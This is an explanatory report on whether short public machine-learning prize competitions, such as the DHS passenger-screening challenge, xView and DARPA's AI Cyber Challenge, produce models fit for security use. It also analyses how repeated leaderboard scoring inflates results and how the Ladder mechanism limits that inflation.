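# Can short public prize competitions produce models fit for high-stakes security use?

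## What does a prize competition measure, and what does security use require?

In a machine-learning prize competition, an organiser publishes a prediction problem and some data, outsiders build models, and a computer ranks the models by their scores on data the entrants have not seen. Companies, scientific bodies and government agencies that need to detect threats all run such contests. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which once ran one to improve the software in airport body scanners, opened its latest on 8 September 2026. According to the official page, *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026), the contest is for algorithms that find known and unknown biological threats in metagenomic data, meaning the mixed DNA of everything in an environmental sample. Eight finalists are now in the second of three stages, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists*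 (2026), and the winner will receive up to $450,000 from a pool of just under $1 million.

An agency that pays for a prize competition gets a ranking and a handful of models. It may then consider fielding one of the models, meaning using it in operations, where its outputs affect decisions about whom to search or what to seize. Whether the ranking justifies fielding a model depends on what the score measures.

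### One entry from start to finish

Suppose an agency runs a contest for software that finds weapons in X-ray images of bags. (The contest and its numbers are invented.) The agency collects 16,000 images, labels each one "weapon" or "no weapon", and publishes 10,000 of them with their labels as training data. The other 6,000 are the holdout, or test set, which the agency keeps from contestants and uses only to score their models.

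A team submits its first model, and the contest website reports that it classified 88% of images correctly. This score is based on only 2,000 of the 6,000 holdout images, and it determines the team's place on the public leaderboard, which is shown while the contest runs. The team repeatedly changes its model and resubmits it, keeping only the changes that raise the score. After sixty more submissions, the score is 94%. For every submission, the website has also computed, but not shown, a second score on the other 4,000 images.

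Before the deadline, the team chooses its final entries, usually two on the contest platform Kaggle, according to a handbook published by Packt. The organiser then reveals the private leaderboard, the final ranking based on the hidden scores. The team's best entry gets 92%, two points below its public score. Other teams have lost more or less than that, so the order changes, which is called the shakeup. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) points out that an entrant could lead the public ranking for a month and still finish last. The organiser checks that the leaders followed the rules and pays them.

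Organisers usually divide the holdout at random, as Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains. The public and private parts therefore differ only by chance, and a model built without seeing the public scores should do about equally well on both. Chance differences are smaller when the parts are larger. An accuracy p on n independent cases has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), which is about 0.5 points for the invented team's public score and 0.4 for its private one. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 1.3 points between them. The team's private score was 2 points lower than its public one, and the more likely cause is its sixty rounds of revision, in which it kept some changes that happened to suit only the 2,000 public images. This is called adaptive overfitting, which means fitting a model to the chance features of a test set by using its reported scores to choose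 the next attempt.

Random division also limits what the private score can show, because both parts come from the same scanners, staged weapons and weeks of collection. If those images differ from the ones at a working checkpoint, both parts differ in the same way, and the gap between the public and private scores will not reflect the difference.

Some platforms include the public part of the test set in the final score. In the DrivenData forum thread *Is the leaderboard test set the final test set?*, a staff member wrote that the company's public leaderboard generally uses a third to a half of the test set, while the final score in that contest covered all of it. This overlap makes a team's drop look smaller than it is. If a share q of the test set is public, the drop from public to final score is (1−q) times the true difference between the team's scores on the public and private parts.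 With a third of the test set public, the invented team's 2-point drop would appear as about 1.3 points.

The score is a statistical estimate. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) distinguish a model's empirical error, its average error on the test cases, from its expected error, the average it would have over unlimited new cases from the same source. Empirical error is a valid measure of expected error under three conditions: the test data are independent of the model, the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. Once an entrant revises a model in response to its public score, the test data behind that score are no longer independent of the model. A private score that nobody saw before the deadline can meet all three conditions. But because the cases must come from one fixed distribution, the result applies only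 to new cases from the same source as the test data.

A stricter format holds back the final test set until the models are frozen. Bönisch and Losaria describe a contest for the trading firm Optiver in which the submitted models had to predict the closing prices of hundreds of Nasdaq stocks on real market data after entries closed. Those predictions alone decided the final ranking. This design guards against adaptive overfitting and also tests how the models hold up over time, which a random split does not. Intelligence Community News' *DHS S&T announces winners in $1.5M passenger screening algorithm challenge* reports that the DHS body-scanner contest also had a second stage, with a larger holdout.

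Some two-stage competitions let entrants change their models between stages. The MAFAT Radar Challenge asked entrants to tell humans from animals in radar tracks. Its organisers said in *This is a two-stage competition!* (Mafat_Challenge, 2020) that they would release the labels of the first test set, issue a new unlabelled one, and let entrants retrain before submitting at most two sets of predictions. The second stage had no leaderboard for entrants to tune against. But entrants did not have to upload their models before the new data came out, so the organisers could not confirm that entrants had designed their models before seeing the data used to judge them.

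### What "fit for security use" means

Airport screening has the clearest official requirements. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency that runs US checkpoints, writes a detection standard for each type of screening machine. Each standard lists the prohibited items the machine must detect, the minimum detection rate and the maximum false alarm rate, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. The figures are classified. For explosives, the standards also set the minimum mass and the range of densities that the machine must detect. Laboratory certification checks the detection rate for each category of explosive, so a good average over all threats would not be enough.

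The following definition is based on this practice and on the fact that people try to defeat screening. A model is fit for security use if it meets a stated detection rate and a stated false alarm rate, at a fixed operating threshold, on field data, with attackers present.

The detection rate is the share of real threats that a system flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Most detectors produce a number, say between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alarm when that number is above an operating threshold. Neither rate has a value until someone sets that threshold. Lowering it catches more weapons but also stops more innocent people. In a protocol for testing explosives detectors, the National Academies draw attention to this trade-off and also list the rate at which bags get through the machine. TSA screened roughly 2.8 million passengers a day in 2019,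 according to GAO. If every passenger went through the same detector, each additional percentage point of false alarms would mean about 28,000 more people to check by hand every day.

Field data are the images, signals or samples that the system processes where it is used, with real luggage, worn equipment and hurried staff. The definition also includes attackers, who are absent from most machine-learning contests. People who smuggle explosives change their methods. According to GAO, homemade explosives began replacing military and conventional ones as terrorists' preferred tool in the early 2000s, and they are harder to distinguish from the harmless gels and liquids in a traveller's bag. Inspectors therefore play the attacker. In the undercover "red team" tests described in CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, they tried to carry simulated weapons and explosives past airport screeners.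 They then questioned whether the technology could detect threats in footwear well enough to support a 2025 rule letting passengers keep their shoes on.

### Four scores and three gaps

Between the public leaderboard and the checkpoint lie two more scores that an agency can obtain. One is the private score. The other comes from a test-set replication, in which someone collects a new test set by the original procedure and scores the existing models on it. With all four in hand, the whole fall splits exactly:

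public − field = (public − private) + (private − replication) + (replication − field)

The equation is true by arithmetic, since the middle terms cancel. Its use is that each bracket has different main causes.

The first bracket covers adaptive overfitting to the public part of the holdout and chance effects of how the data was split. The second covers whatever changed when someone repeated the data collection, including small, unintended differences in procedure, and chance variation in the new sample. The third covers distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use, including the effects of everything attackers do in response.

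The invented bag-screening team might fare like this:

| Score | Data | Invented accuracy | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2,000 holdout images, scores visible | 94% | – |
| Private | 4,000 holdout images, scores hidden | 92% | 2 points |
| Replication | New images, same procedure | 88% | 4 points |
| Field | Bags at a working checkpoint | 79% | 9 points |

The contest reveals only 2 points of the 15-point total fall. An agency that saw only the leaderboards would notice a mild shakeup and might well call the model robust, though it would lose another 13 points in the field. Real proportions could be quite different, and a bracket can even be negative. If the organisers filled the holdout with unusually well-hidden weapons, the model may do better in the field than in the contest.

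The scheme adapts one from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks. They divide the change in error between the old and new test sets into an adaptivity gap (the difference between a model's score on a reused test set and its expected score on new data from the same source), a distribution gap between the old and new sources, and a remainder due to random sampling. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applies the same breakdown to a reading-comprehension leaderboard. Two quantities in the breakdown are expected errors, which nobody can observe, and Recht and colleagues concede that they could not tell the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for a single model. They write that it would have helped if the benchmarks' creators had randomly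 split off a second test set and hidden it for years. A prize competition does much the same over a shorter period, so its first bracket is clearer evidence about overfitting than most academic benchmarks can offer.

The field score is the hardest of the four to get. TSA guidance tells test teams to measure detection rate, false alarm rate and throughput in the operational environment. But when TSA tested an air cargo scanner between January 2020 and April 2021, its staff could not use live explosives on site, so they checked image quality with the manufacturer's test kit. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* found that they had never validated the kit as a substitute, so the laboratory detection rate was not confirmed in the field. An agency in that position does not know its third bracket, even if the contest was run carefully.

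A total of zero would not show that a model is fit for security use either. Suppose one bag in a thousand holds a weapon, both in the holdout and at the checkpoint. A model that never raises an alarm is then 99.9% accurate on all four datasets, so every bracket is zero even though the model detects nothing. The identity applies equally well to detection rates at a fixed threshold, and security evaluations should use those instead of accuracy.

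### The case for prizes

Agencies still have good reasons to run these contests, mainly to reach people they would never otherwise hire. Before the body-scanner contest, DHS got its detection algorithms from the scanner makers, and FedScoop's *TSA wants your best passenger screening algorithms* describes those algorithms as expensive, hard to update and prone to false alarms. HSToday reported that the official who announced the winners spoke of finding "non-traditional performers that might otherwise be overlooked". In *Prize Competitions for R&D*, Fortune and Lewis of DHS also argue that prizes reach outsiders, complement industrial research, and give a cheap way to "fail fast" or succeed fast. They were presenting their own directorate's programme, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising, but they add that organisers must align what the contest produces with operational requirements.

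Prize money is small compared with spending on security technology. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent $180,000 on prizes in a contest to trace the origin of biological threats, according to its *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026). TSA committed about $1.4 billion to screening technology and related services between December 2014 and July 2018. The DARPA contest cost more than its prizes, because Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also had to prepare the data, which ran to at least 600 terabytes in the final round.

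That contest opened in March 2026 and had its final winners by 1 July. The body-scanner contest took six months from announcement to scoring. TSA took two to seven years to put the detection standards that GAO reviewed into effect. This comparison favors the contests, because TSA's time includes developing the machines, certifying them in a laboratory, testing their reliability and trying them out in airports, and a contest ends before most of that work begins.

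Lastly, a contest gives everyone the same test. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, DARPA adopted this idea in the late 1980s, after researchers had spent years promising machine translation and vision and delivering neither. Its Common Task Framework gave all teams one concrete problem, public training data and a score on unseen data, so funders could see who was making progress. The method has worked better than its theory would suggest. Moritz Hardt writes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that benchmarks worked even though machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet, against statisticians' advice to lock them away. A shared test is a real gain for an agency choosing between suppliers who each quote results on their own data. But it only ranks the entries, and even the best may fall short of the detection rate the agency requires.

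## What became of the models that won security competitions?

The DHS Passenger Screening Algorithm Challenge, a body-scanner contest held in 2017 and 2018, paid $1.5 million to eight winners. No winning model has been publicly reported in use at an airport. Results from some other government contests have been used in work on satellite images and software flaws. Adoption depended more on the systems a winning entry had to connect to, and on whether anyone could check its output, than on its leaderboard score.

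### The Passenger Screening Algorithm Challenge

An airport body scanner bounces short radio waves off a passenger and builds an image from the echoes. Congress requires the machines to pick out suspicious objects automatically, which protects passengers' privacy. DHS and TSA wanted better detection software, particularly for small objects hidden on the body.

The organizers supplied scans of about 1,000 volunteers in several formats, and entrants had six months to train models on them. Results on the larger holdout set in the second stage determined who won prize money. Fortune and Lewis count 11,510 entrants, but only 508 submissions in the first round and 149 in the second.

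The winners' methods varied, according to Intelligence Community News. Jeremy Walthers took the $500,000 first prize with an array of deep-learning models customised to process images from multiple views. Sergei Fotin won $300,000 for combining two- and three-dimensional versions of the data. David Odaibo and Thomas Anthony shared $200,000 for a two-stage model. Five more entries won $100,000 each. One divided the scan into body regions before searching it, and another added synthetic data to its training set.

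Fortune and Lewis write that the algorithms exceeded their team's optimistic expectations. They also found the problem bigger than they had anticipated, because locating an object on the body was as hard as detecting it. Location matters at a checkpoint because an officer pats down the place the machine indicates. The models had the advantage of outputting a confidence for each prediction instead of a yes or no, so TSA could choose an operating threshold afterwards and plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold.

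### From the leaderboard to a laboratory

When DHS announced the winners in July 2018, it said it would next test the algorithms on more sets of images. The Department of Energy's Sandia National Laboratories named some of the evaluators in its slides *Open Threat Assessment Platform* (2019): the contractor Noblis, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and DHS's own Transportation Security Laboratory. Two of the three had ties to the contest. The Transportation Security Laboratory is part of the directorate that ran it, and Lewis, who helped present its results, worked for Noblis. The slides describe the algorithms' performance as "excellent" but give no rates.

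Sandia's job was to make the winning models work with a scanner. Each winner had written their software differently, so Sandia "wrapped" the programs in a common interface that let a scanner send an image and get back a result. It also packaged them to run on different operating systems. By the time of the slides, the algorithms had run through this interface, and engineers had connected them to a prototype scanner the week before.

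The prototype was the High Definition-Advanced Imaging Technology scanner, or HD-AIT, which also produced the contest's images. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had been developing it with DHS since 2011. The company Liberty Defense licensed the design in March 2021, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Collaboration and crowdsourcing propel HD-AIT airport screening technology to commercialization* (2021). The licence was exclusive for three years and required the machines to work with government-owned detection algorithms. That requirement left room for outside software but did not commit anyone to using the contest winners.

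Progress after that was slow. Sandia Lab News' *Opening architecture to make air travel safer and easier* reported that the team behind the common interface hoped to be in select airports by late 2022. In May 2023 Liberty was still developing a kit to upgrade existing scanners under a TSA award. AviationPros' *Liberty Progresses Retrofit Kit for Improved TSA Airport Security Checkpoint Passenger Screening* (2023) puts the award at $1.75 million over 18 months. The kit uses a wider band of radio frequencies than the old machines and needed a waiver from the Federal Communications Commission. Liberty Defense (2025) announced the waiver in January 2025, and the company delivered a working kit to the Transportation Security Laboratory in August 2025.

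In the latest news, from December 2025, Liberty Defense said that TSA had paid for design improvements and outside certification testing. That testing, which the hardware needs, covers radio emissions and safety but does not measure how many weapons the software finds.

### What the delay shows about the algorithms

None of these delays is evidence against the winning models, because even a perfect detector would have been delayed just as long by the wait for the radio waiver and the redesigned kit. The successful connection to the prototype in 2019 is only weak evidence in their favour, since it showed that the programs ran on the machine but not how well they detected threats.

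Judging the models directly would require knowing how far their performance fell from the private score to a fresh set of scans, and how much further it fell at a working checkpoint. The evaluators may well have measured the first drop when they tried the models on additional images, but DHS has not published the result. There is no public detection rate or false alarm rate from the field either. Some of this secrecy is deliberate, because TSA classifies its detection requirements and a published miss rate would help smugglers. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a model failed its evaluation or passed but has not yet been deployed on a scanner.

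In any case, the 2018 models may need changes before an airport could use them. In September 2025 Liberty Defense said that the kit would collect data "critical to training the third-party threat detection algorithms". If software for the new machine still needs training on images from that machine, the contest's lasting products may be the winners' methods and the common interface, more than the models themselves.

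Sandia's slides also describe large, accurately labelled sets of scans, rather than machine-learning skill, as the "chokepoint" in developing better detection software. On that view, the contest worked because DHS had collected scans that it could share with outsiders, and an agency that uses prize money to attract skilled people still has to gather the data.

Outside software can get through TSA's process. In July 2026 SeeTrue (2026), a screening software company, announced TSA certification for a program that finds prohibited items in images from the Analogic ConneCT, a baggage scanner already in airports. It said its screening software was running at several US airports serving World Cup host cities. This is a vendor's announcement, and screening bags is a different problem from screening bodies. Unlike the contest winners, SeeTrue could also add its program to a certified machine that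 airports had already installed.

### Contests on satellite images

The xView contests run by the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, have produced more practical results. For xView2, in 2019, entrants built models that compare satellite photographs from before and after a disaster and grade the damage to each building. Tate Ryan-Mosley reported in MIT Technology Review in February 2023 that the California National Guard and Australia's geospatial intelligence agency had used xView2 to respond to wildfires. After that month's earthquake in Turkey, search-and-rescue teams used it in the city of Adıyaman. Ritwik Gupta, a DIU scientist on the project, told the magazine that it had helped workers find damaged areas they had not known about.

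DIU worked with the non-profit Global Fishing Watch on xView3, which opened in 2021. Entrants had to find ships in satellite radar images, including fishing boats that broadcast no position and may be fishing illegally. The Allen Institute for AI, which runs a free ship-monitoring service called Skylight, entered a team. By 2023 its engineers had a radar ship detector running in Skylight on new images as they arrived. The institute was both an entrant and a future user, so its own staff could keep improving the model after the contest.

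These models were used in practice, but there is less evidence that they worked well. Gupta was describing his own project, and a report that a map revealed some unknown damage is not evidence of how much it missed. But the way people use the output limits the harm from a mistake. A rescue team that reaches an undamaged street loses time and learns that the map was wrong. Teams also have other information, such as calls for help, so they do not assume that an unmarked building is undamaged. Similarly, an analyst can compare a radar detection with ships' broadcast positions before sending a patrol boat.

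### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-documented case is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and asked for systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Its organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, such as the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. DARPA (2024) reported that the semifinal entrants found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. Seven of the 42 teams went on to the final in August 2025 and had to agree to release their systems to the public.

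In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The announcement describes the 43 as 68% of the vulnerabilities identified, but they are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them.

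The systems were cheap to run. DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any success as a task, such as a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, or a correct verdict on a flaw report. Total spending on computing and language models was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws found, planted and real. That includes the patches and all the effort that seven teams spent on finding the same flaws, but not two years of development or roughly $30 million in prizes.

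This contest had an advantage over the body-scanner contest because its test material was almost the same as the field material. The systems searched programs that people actually use. Most of the planted flaws were artificial, but the systems also found 18 unplanted flaws during the contest, and those count as field results.

The ranking is harder to interpret. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed all seven systems' code and the organisers' records in *SoK* and conclude that stability and accuracy decided the order. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits, and built most of that lead after close rivals' systems stopped working partway through the 143-hour run. Ordinary fuzzing, which bombards a program with varied inputs until something breaks, could find 34 of the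 63 planted flaws in laboratory conditions. A system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

The scoring was also lenient about errors, although an agency might reasonably want to reward reliability. A team lost only about 6% of its points on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong. Theori finished third with a patch accuracy of 31.7%, or about two bad patches for every good one. Open-source maintainers, who mostly have little money or time, would hardly tolerate that rate. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *OSS-CRS* that the curl project ended its bug bounty programme after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

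More than six months after the final, Chin and colleagues found that all seven systems were largely unusable outside the teams that had built them, even though the code had been released. The winning system, ATLANTIS, needed more than 20 virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud, in an environment that the organisers had since shut down. Each team had also built its own tools for tracking spending and testing patches, so nobody could easily combine one team's flaw-finder with another's patcher. Chin and colleagues, who also come mainly from Georgia Tech, wrote a common framework and moved ATLANTIS onto it. It then found 10 previously unknown flaws in eight projects, three of them of high severity. Sandia did the same kind of adaptation work for the body-scanner winners, and in both cases the winning entries still needed it after the prizes were paid.

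By spring 2026 the framework had a permanent home at the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, where Georgia Tech (2026) says it gets mentoring and community support. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives later tallies for three of the teams:

| Team | Place in final | Flaws found since the contest | Outcome reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1st | 25, in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed with fixes in progress |
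| FuzzingBrain | 4th | 62, in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 fixed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 6th | 22, of which 12 relate to the Linux kernel | – |

The teams put different amounts of effort into different software, so the table is not a fair comparison between them. It does show that a system can be useful without having won. The sixth-placed team scored few points for patches because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted them. An agency that funded only the winner would have missed most of the flaws in this table.

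In most of these cases, the inventors are still running their own tools on other people's software. DARPA set aside a further $1.4 million for teams that integrate the technology into software used in critical infrastructure. Routine use by the people who maintain that software would be stronger evidence of adoption.

### Why a patch is easier to trust than an alarm

When one of these systems reports a flaw in a program, it supplies an input meant to make the program crash, and anyone can run the program on that input to check. If the system also supplies a patch, the maintainer can apply it to a copy, confirm that the crash is gone, run the program's usual tests and read the changed lines. The patch goes into the version people use only after these checks, and the maintainer can remove it if it causes trouble later.

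All of these checks apply to one particular patch. A maintainer needs to know how often the system is right in general only to decide whether its suggestions are worth the time. A system that is wrong half the time wastes effort but doesn't necessarily cause damage.

A body scanner's decision offers much less to check. An officer can search a passenger who sets off the alarm and find out whether it was right, but a passenger who doesn't set it off walks on, so the dangerous mistakes, missed weapons, go unnoticed in normal operation. The agency's confidence in clearing a passenger therefore has to come from the model's detection rate, measured beforehand on other people, and is justified only to the extent that those people resemble this passenger.

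Flaw-finding systems also miss things, and replaying the crashes they found can't reveal the flaws they missed. But a missed flaw leaves the program as it was, and other tools and people can keep looking for it, whereas a missed weapon gets through the checkpoint because the machine has cleared the person carrying it. Flaw-finding would have the same problem if a company treated an AI system's failure to find flaws as clearance and stopped other security testing.

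Automatic checks also pass many wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues tested two simple patching agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025. Two people reviewed the patches that passed every automatic check and found that between 38% and 46% were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by capping the number of times an endless loop could run. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The finalists' systems mostly did better, with 83.8% of Team Atlanta's patches correct. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that a later review of 630 AI-written patches found 20–40% were wrong despite passing automatic checks.

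Trust in a patch depends partly on a person reading it, which takes time. Zhang and colleagues' review took two person-weeks. Specialists at the firm Ada Logics reproduced each of the real flaws found in the final before anyone contacted the maintainers. They confirmed 27, more than DARPA's early count of 18, though Woeste notes that some were not security problems by the affected project's own standards and that the projects had already fixed others. This sort of delay is workable for a software project but not for a checkpoint with a queue of passengers.

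### Defence prizes in 2026

The Pentagon has recently tied prizes more closely to purchases. In January 2026 it opened a $100 million contest for software that lets one person direct a mixed fleet of drones by voice, text or touch. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) sets out terms sharply different from those of a Kaggle contest. Companies work alongside military operators through increasingly difficult rounds. Those that cannot complete a round drop out, and those that perform well can go straight to follow-on contracts.

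The outcome of the Pentagon's drone swarm contest is not yet known. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew in February, after an internal ethics review, even though its proposal had been among the successful ones. On 19 November the Pentagon said it would publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Google's exit suggests that when an agency relies on outsiders, a successful entrant may not want the work that follows.

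Another Pentagon programme, Drone Dominance, has already led to deliveries of small attack drones, which it orders from the best performers in competitive trials called Gauntlets. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that 11 firms received orders after the first Gauntlet, under a plan to spend about $150 million on 30,000 drones. By June the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more to the armed services, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). After the second Gauntlet, Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, put the planned purchase at about 60,000. These drones are physical weapons, and a buyer can inspect and fly samples from each delivery, so the speed of these purchases is weak evidence of how fast an agency could responsibly buy a threat detector.

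A contest more like the body-scanner one ended in December 2025, when the start-up MatrixSpace won $500,000 for a low-cost sensor that detects small drones (Defense Innovation Unit, 2025). Like the scanner software, such a sensor can fail without warning, so its future users will need to know how many drones it misses.

### What separated the fielded results from the others

The results that reached users could be used by organizations or on software that already existed. Disaster agencies were already buying satellite images when xView2 produced its models, and Skylight was already serving people who track ships. The flaw-finding systems worked on existing open-source programs, although the winning system first had to move off the contest's cloud. The body-scanner models depended on a machine that was still a prototype, and both remained in the laboratory.

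It also mattered whether people with a stake in the result kept working on it. Team Atlanta and FuzzingBrain kept developing their systems after the final, and the Allen Institute had its own service to improve. In the body-scanner contest, the winning algorithms went to DHS, then to evaluators and to Sandia, while a separate company took on the scanner, although DHS said it hoped to keep working with the winners. Fortune and Lewis later listed "understand next steps" among the things organisers must take care over when setting up a contest.

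The remaining difference, whether users can check a model's output, is the hardest to address through better planning. Rescue teams, ship analysts and software maintainers could start using imperfect models because they could check the results. An agency could run its next body-scanner contest on images from machines already in airports and sign contracts with the winners in advance, but it would still have no way to check the passengers the software clears. It would have to rely on measured detection rates, whose accuracy depends on the quality of the test.

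## How can repeated scoring on one test set mislead?

The likely error in a test score is easy to calculate when one model is tested once. It grows slowly as more models are scored on the same test set, but it can grow much faster when people use the scores to build the next model, as entrants do with a public leaderboard.

### One model, and ten thousand fixed models

Take a test with n cases, each of which a model gets right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the model's test score lies more than ε from its true accuracy on unlimited new cases from the same source:

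P(|test score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40)/(2n)). With 4,000 cases, ε is 0.0215, so the score will fall within about 2.2 percentage points of the model's true accuracy at least 95% of the time. Because the inequality holds for every possible model, this margin is usually wider than necessary. For a 90% accurate model, the usual normal approximation gives about ±0.9 points.

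The n in the formula is the number of cases used to calculate the rate. If only 200 of 4,000 X-ray images contain a weapon, the detection rate depends on those 200 alone, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±9.6 points. An agency that uses all 4,000 images as n will overstate how precisely it knows the detection rate.

Suppose that 10,000 models take the same test, and that their builders finished all of them before anyone saw a score. The chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the chances for each model. This is called the union bound, and for k models it gives 2k exp(−2ε²n). With k = 10,000 and n = 4,000, the 95% margin is about ±4.0 points for all the models at once. That is less than twice the margin for one model, because the margin depends on k only through its logarithm.

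Repeated scoring can mislead much more when the test set is small. By 2024 the ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). For that many scores and tasks, the same formula gives a margin of error of ±25 points, even if no entrant had learned anything from the scores.

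### Four hundred random guesses

Both calculations assume that the models are independent of the test cases, which stops being true once entrants learn from their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much can then go wrong, using the example of a "boosting attack" by an entrant who never looks at the data.

Suppose a public leaderboard uses 4,000 yes/no cases. The entrant proceeds as follows:

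1. Submit 400 labellings, each made by tossing a coin for every case.
2. Note each public score. If a labelling scored below half, swap every yes and no in it.
3. For each case, take a majority vote of the 400 labellings, and submit the result.

Each random labelling has a true accuracy of 50%, but its public score has a standard error of 0.79 points. After the swaps, every labelling scores above 50% on the public set, by 0.63 points on average. Each of the 400 votes on a public case therefore has a 50.63% chance of being right. The expected number of right votes is about 202.5, with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority is right about 60% of the time, and the public leaderboard shows 60%. On cases outside the public set, each vote still has a 50% chance of being right, so the majority's true accuracy is 50%.

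Blum and Hardt originally had the entrant discard the low-scoring labellings, which would give about 57% here. The idea of swapping the labels in those labellings instead comes from Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*. It works because a labelling slightly worse than chance is as informative as one slightly better. In Zheng's simulation with 1,000 cases, the public score rose from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions.

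The false gain depends on √(k/n), where k is the number of votes and n is the number of test examples. Each labelling's edge is proportional to 1/√n, the size of a typical chance deviation. As k increases, the expected surplus of right votes grows in proportion to k, but the random scatter in the count grows only as √k, so the ratio of surplus to scatter is proportional to √(k/n). While k is small compared with n, the public score is roughly 50% plus 32 points times √(k/n). Four times as many submissions will therefore nearly double the false gain, and a test set four times as large will halve it.

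| Random submissions | Public score after the vote | True accuracy | 95% margin for as many fixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 50% | ±3.2 points |
| 400 | 60% | 50% | ±3.5 points |
| 1,600 | 69% | 50% | ±3.7 points |
| 4,000 | 79% | 50% | ±3.9 points |

The union bound still covers the attack, but only if we count every model the entrant could have ended up with. Each of the 400 scores led to one of two choices, keep or swap, so there were 2⁴⁰⁰ possible final labellings. Replacing k with 2⁴⁰⁰ gives a margin of about ±19 points, which includes the 10-point error. The logarithm of this count is proportional to the number of scores, so the margin no longer grows as slowly as it did for the fixed models.

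Competition platforms round their scores and limit how often people can submit. Rounding does little unless it is coarser than about 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases. For 4,000 cases that is about 1.6 percentage points, but Blum and Hardt report that Kaggle rounded to the fifth decimal place. Submission limits help more, because an entrant allowed three attempts a day would need about four and a half months to submit 400 labellings, though the body-scanner contest lasted longer than that.

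This entrant would gain nothing on a separate private leaderboard, where the final labelling would score about 50%. The danger is greater if the final score includes the public cases, or if an agency later uses the same cases to choose between suppliers. Honest entrants can also accidentally do a mild version of the same thing when they average the models that scored best. However, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found little sign of severe overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle contests.

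One reason for the milder results may not carry over to threat detection. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work showing that reusing a test set does less damage when a model must choose among many classes, because a random guess is then less likely to be right. Many security tasks have only two classes, threat and no threat.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, gives entrants less information. The organiser picks a step size, say one point, and then treats each submission as follows:

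1. Compute its score on the public cases.
2. If the score beats the entrant's best reported score by more than the step, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. It becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

An entrant whose model falls short learns only that it was not a clear improvement. With a step of one point, the reported score can rise at most about a hundred times, however many models the entrant submits. The feedback could therefore lead to far fewer different models, which makes the union bound useful again.

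With a suitable step, the Ladder guarantees that the gap between the reported best score and the true accuracy of the best model so far is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the entrant uses. As with fixed models, the bound grows only slowly with the number of submissions, k. But because it has a cube root instead of a square root, halving the error takes about eight times as many test cases, compared with four times for fixed models. The Ladder also gives no accurate score for models that fail to improve. This restriction makes the guarantee possible, since earlier research had shown, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no practical algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² questions when each may depend on earlier answers.

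The guarantee is weak for contests of ordinary size. Zheng estimates that a precision of 10 points needs about 1,000 cases and a precision of one point needs a million, leaving out constants and logarithms. With those included, Zheng's inequality requires about 22,000 cases for 10 points and nearly 20 million for one point, assuming 400 submissions and 95% confidence.

The Ladder does much better than this against the random labellings. Among 400 random scores, only six or seven will set a new record, even if any improvement counts, so the entrant has very few useful labellings to combine by vote. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the final public score was no further from 50% than the score of the luckiest random labelling.

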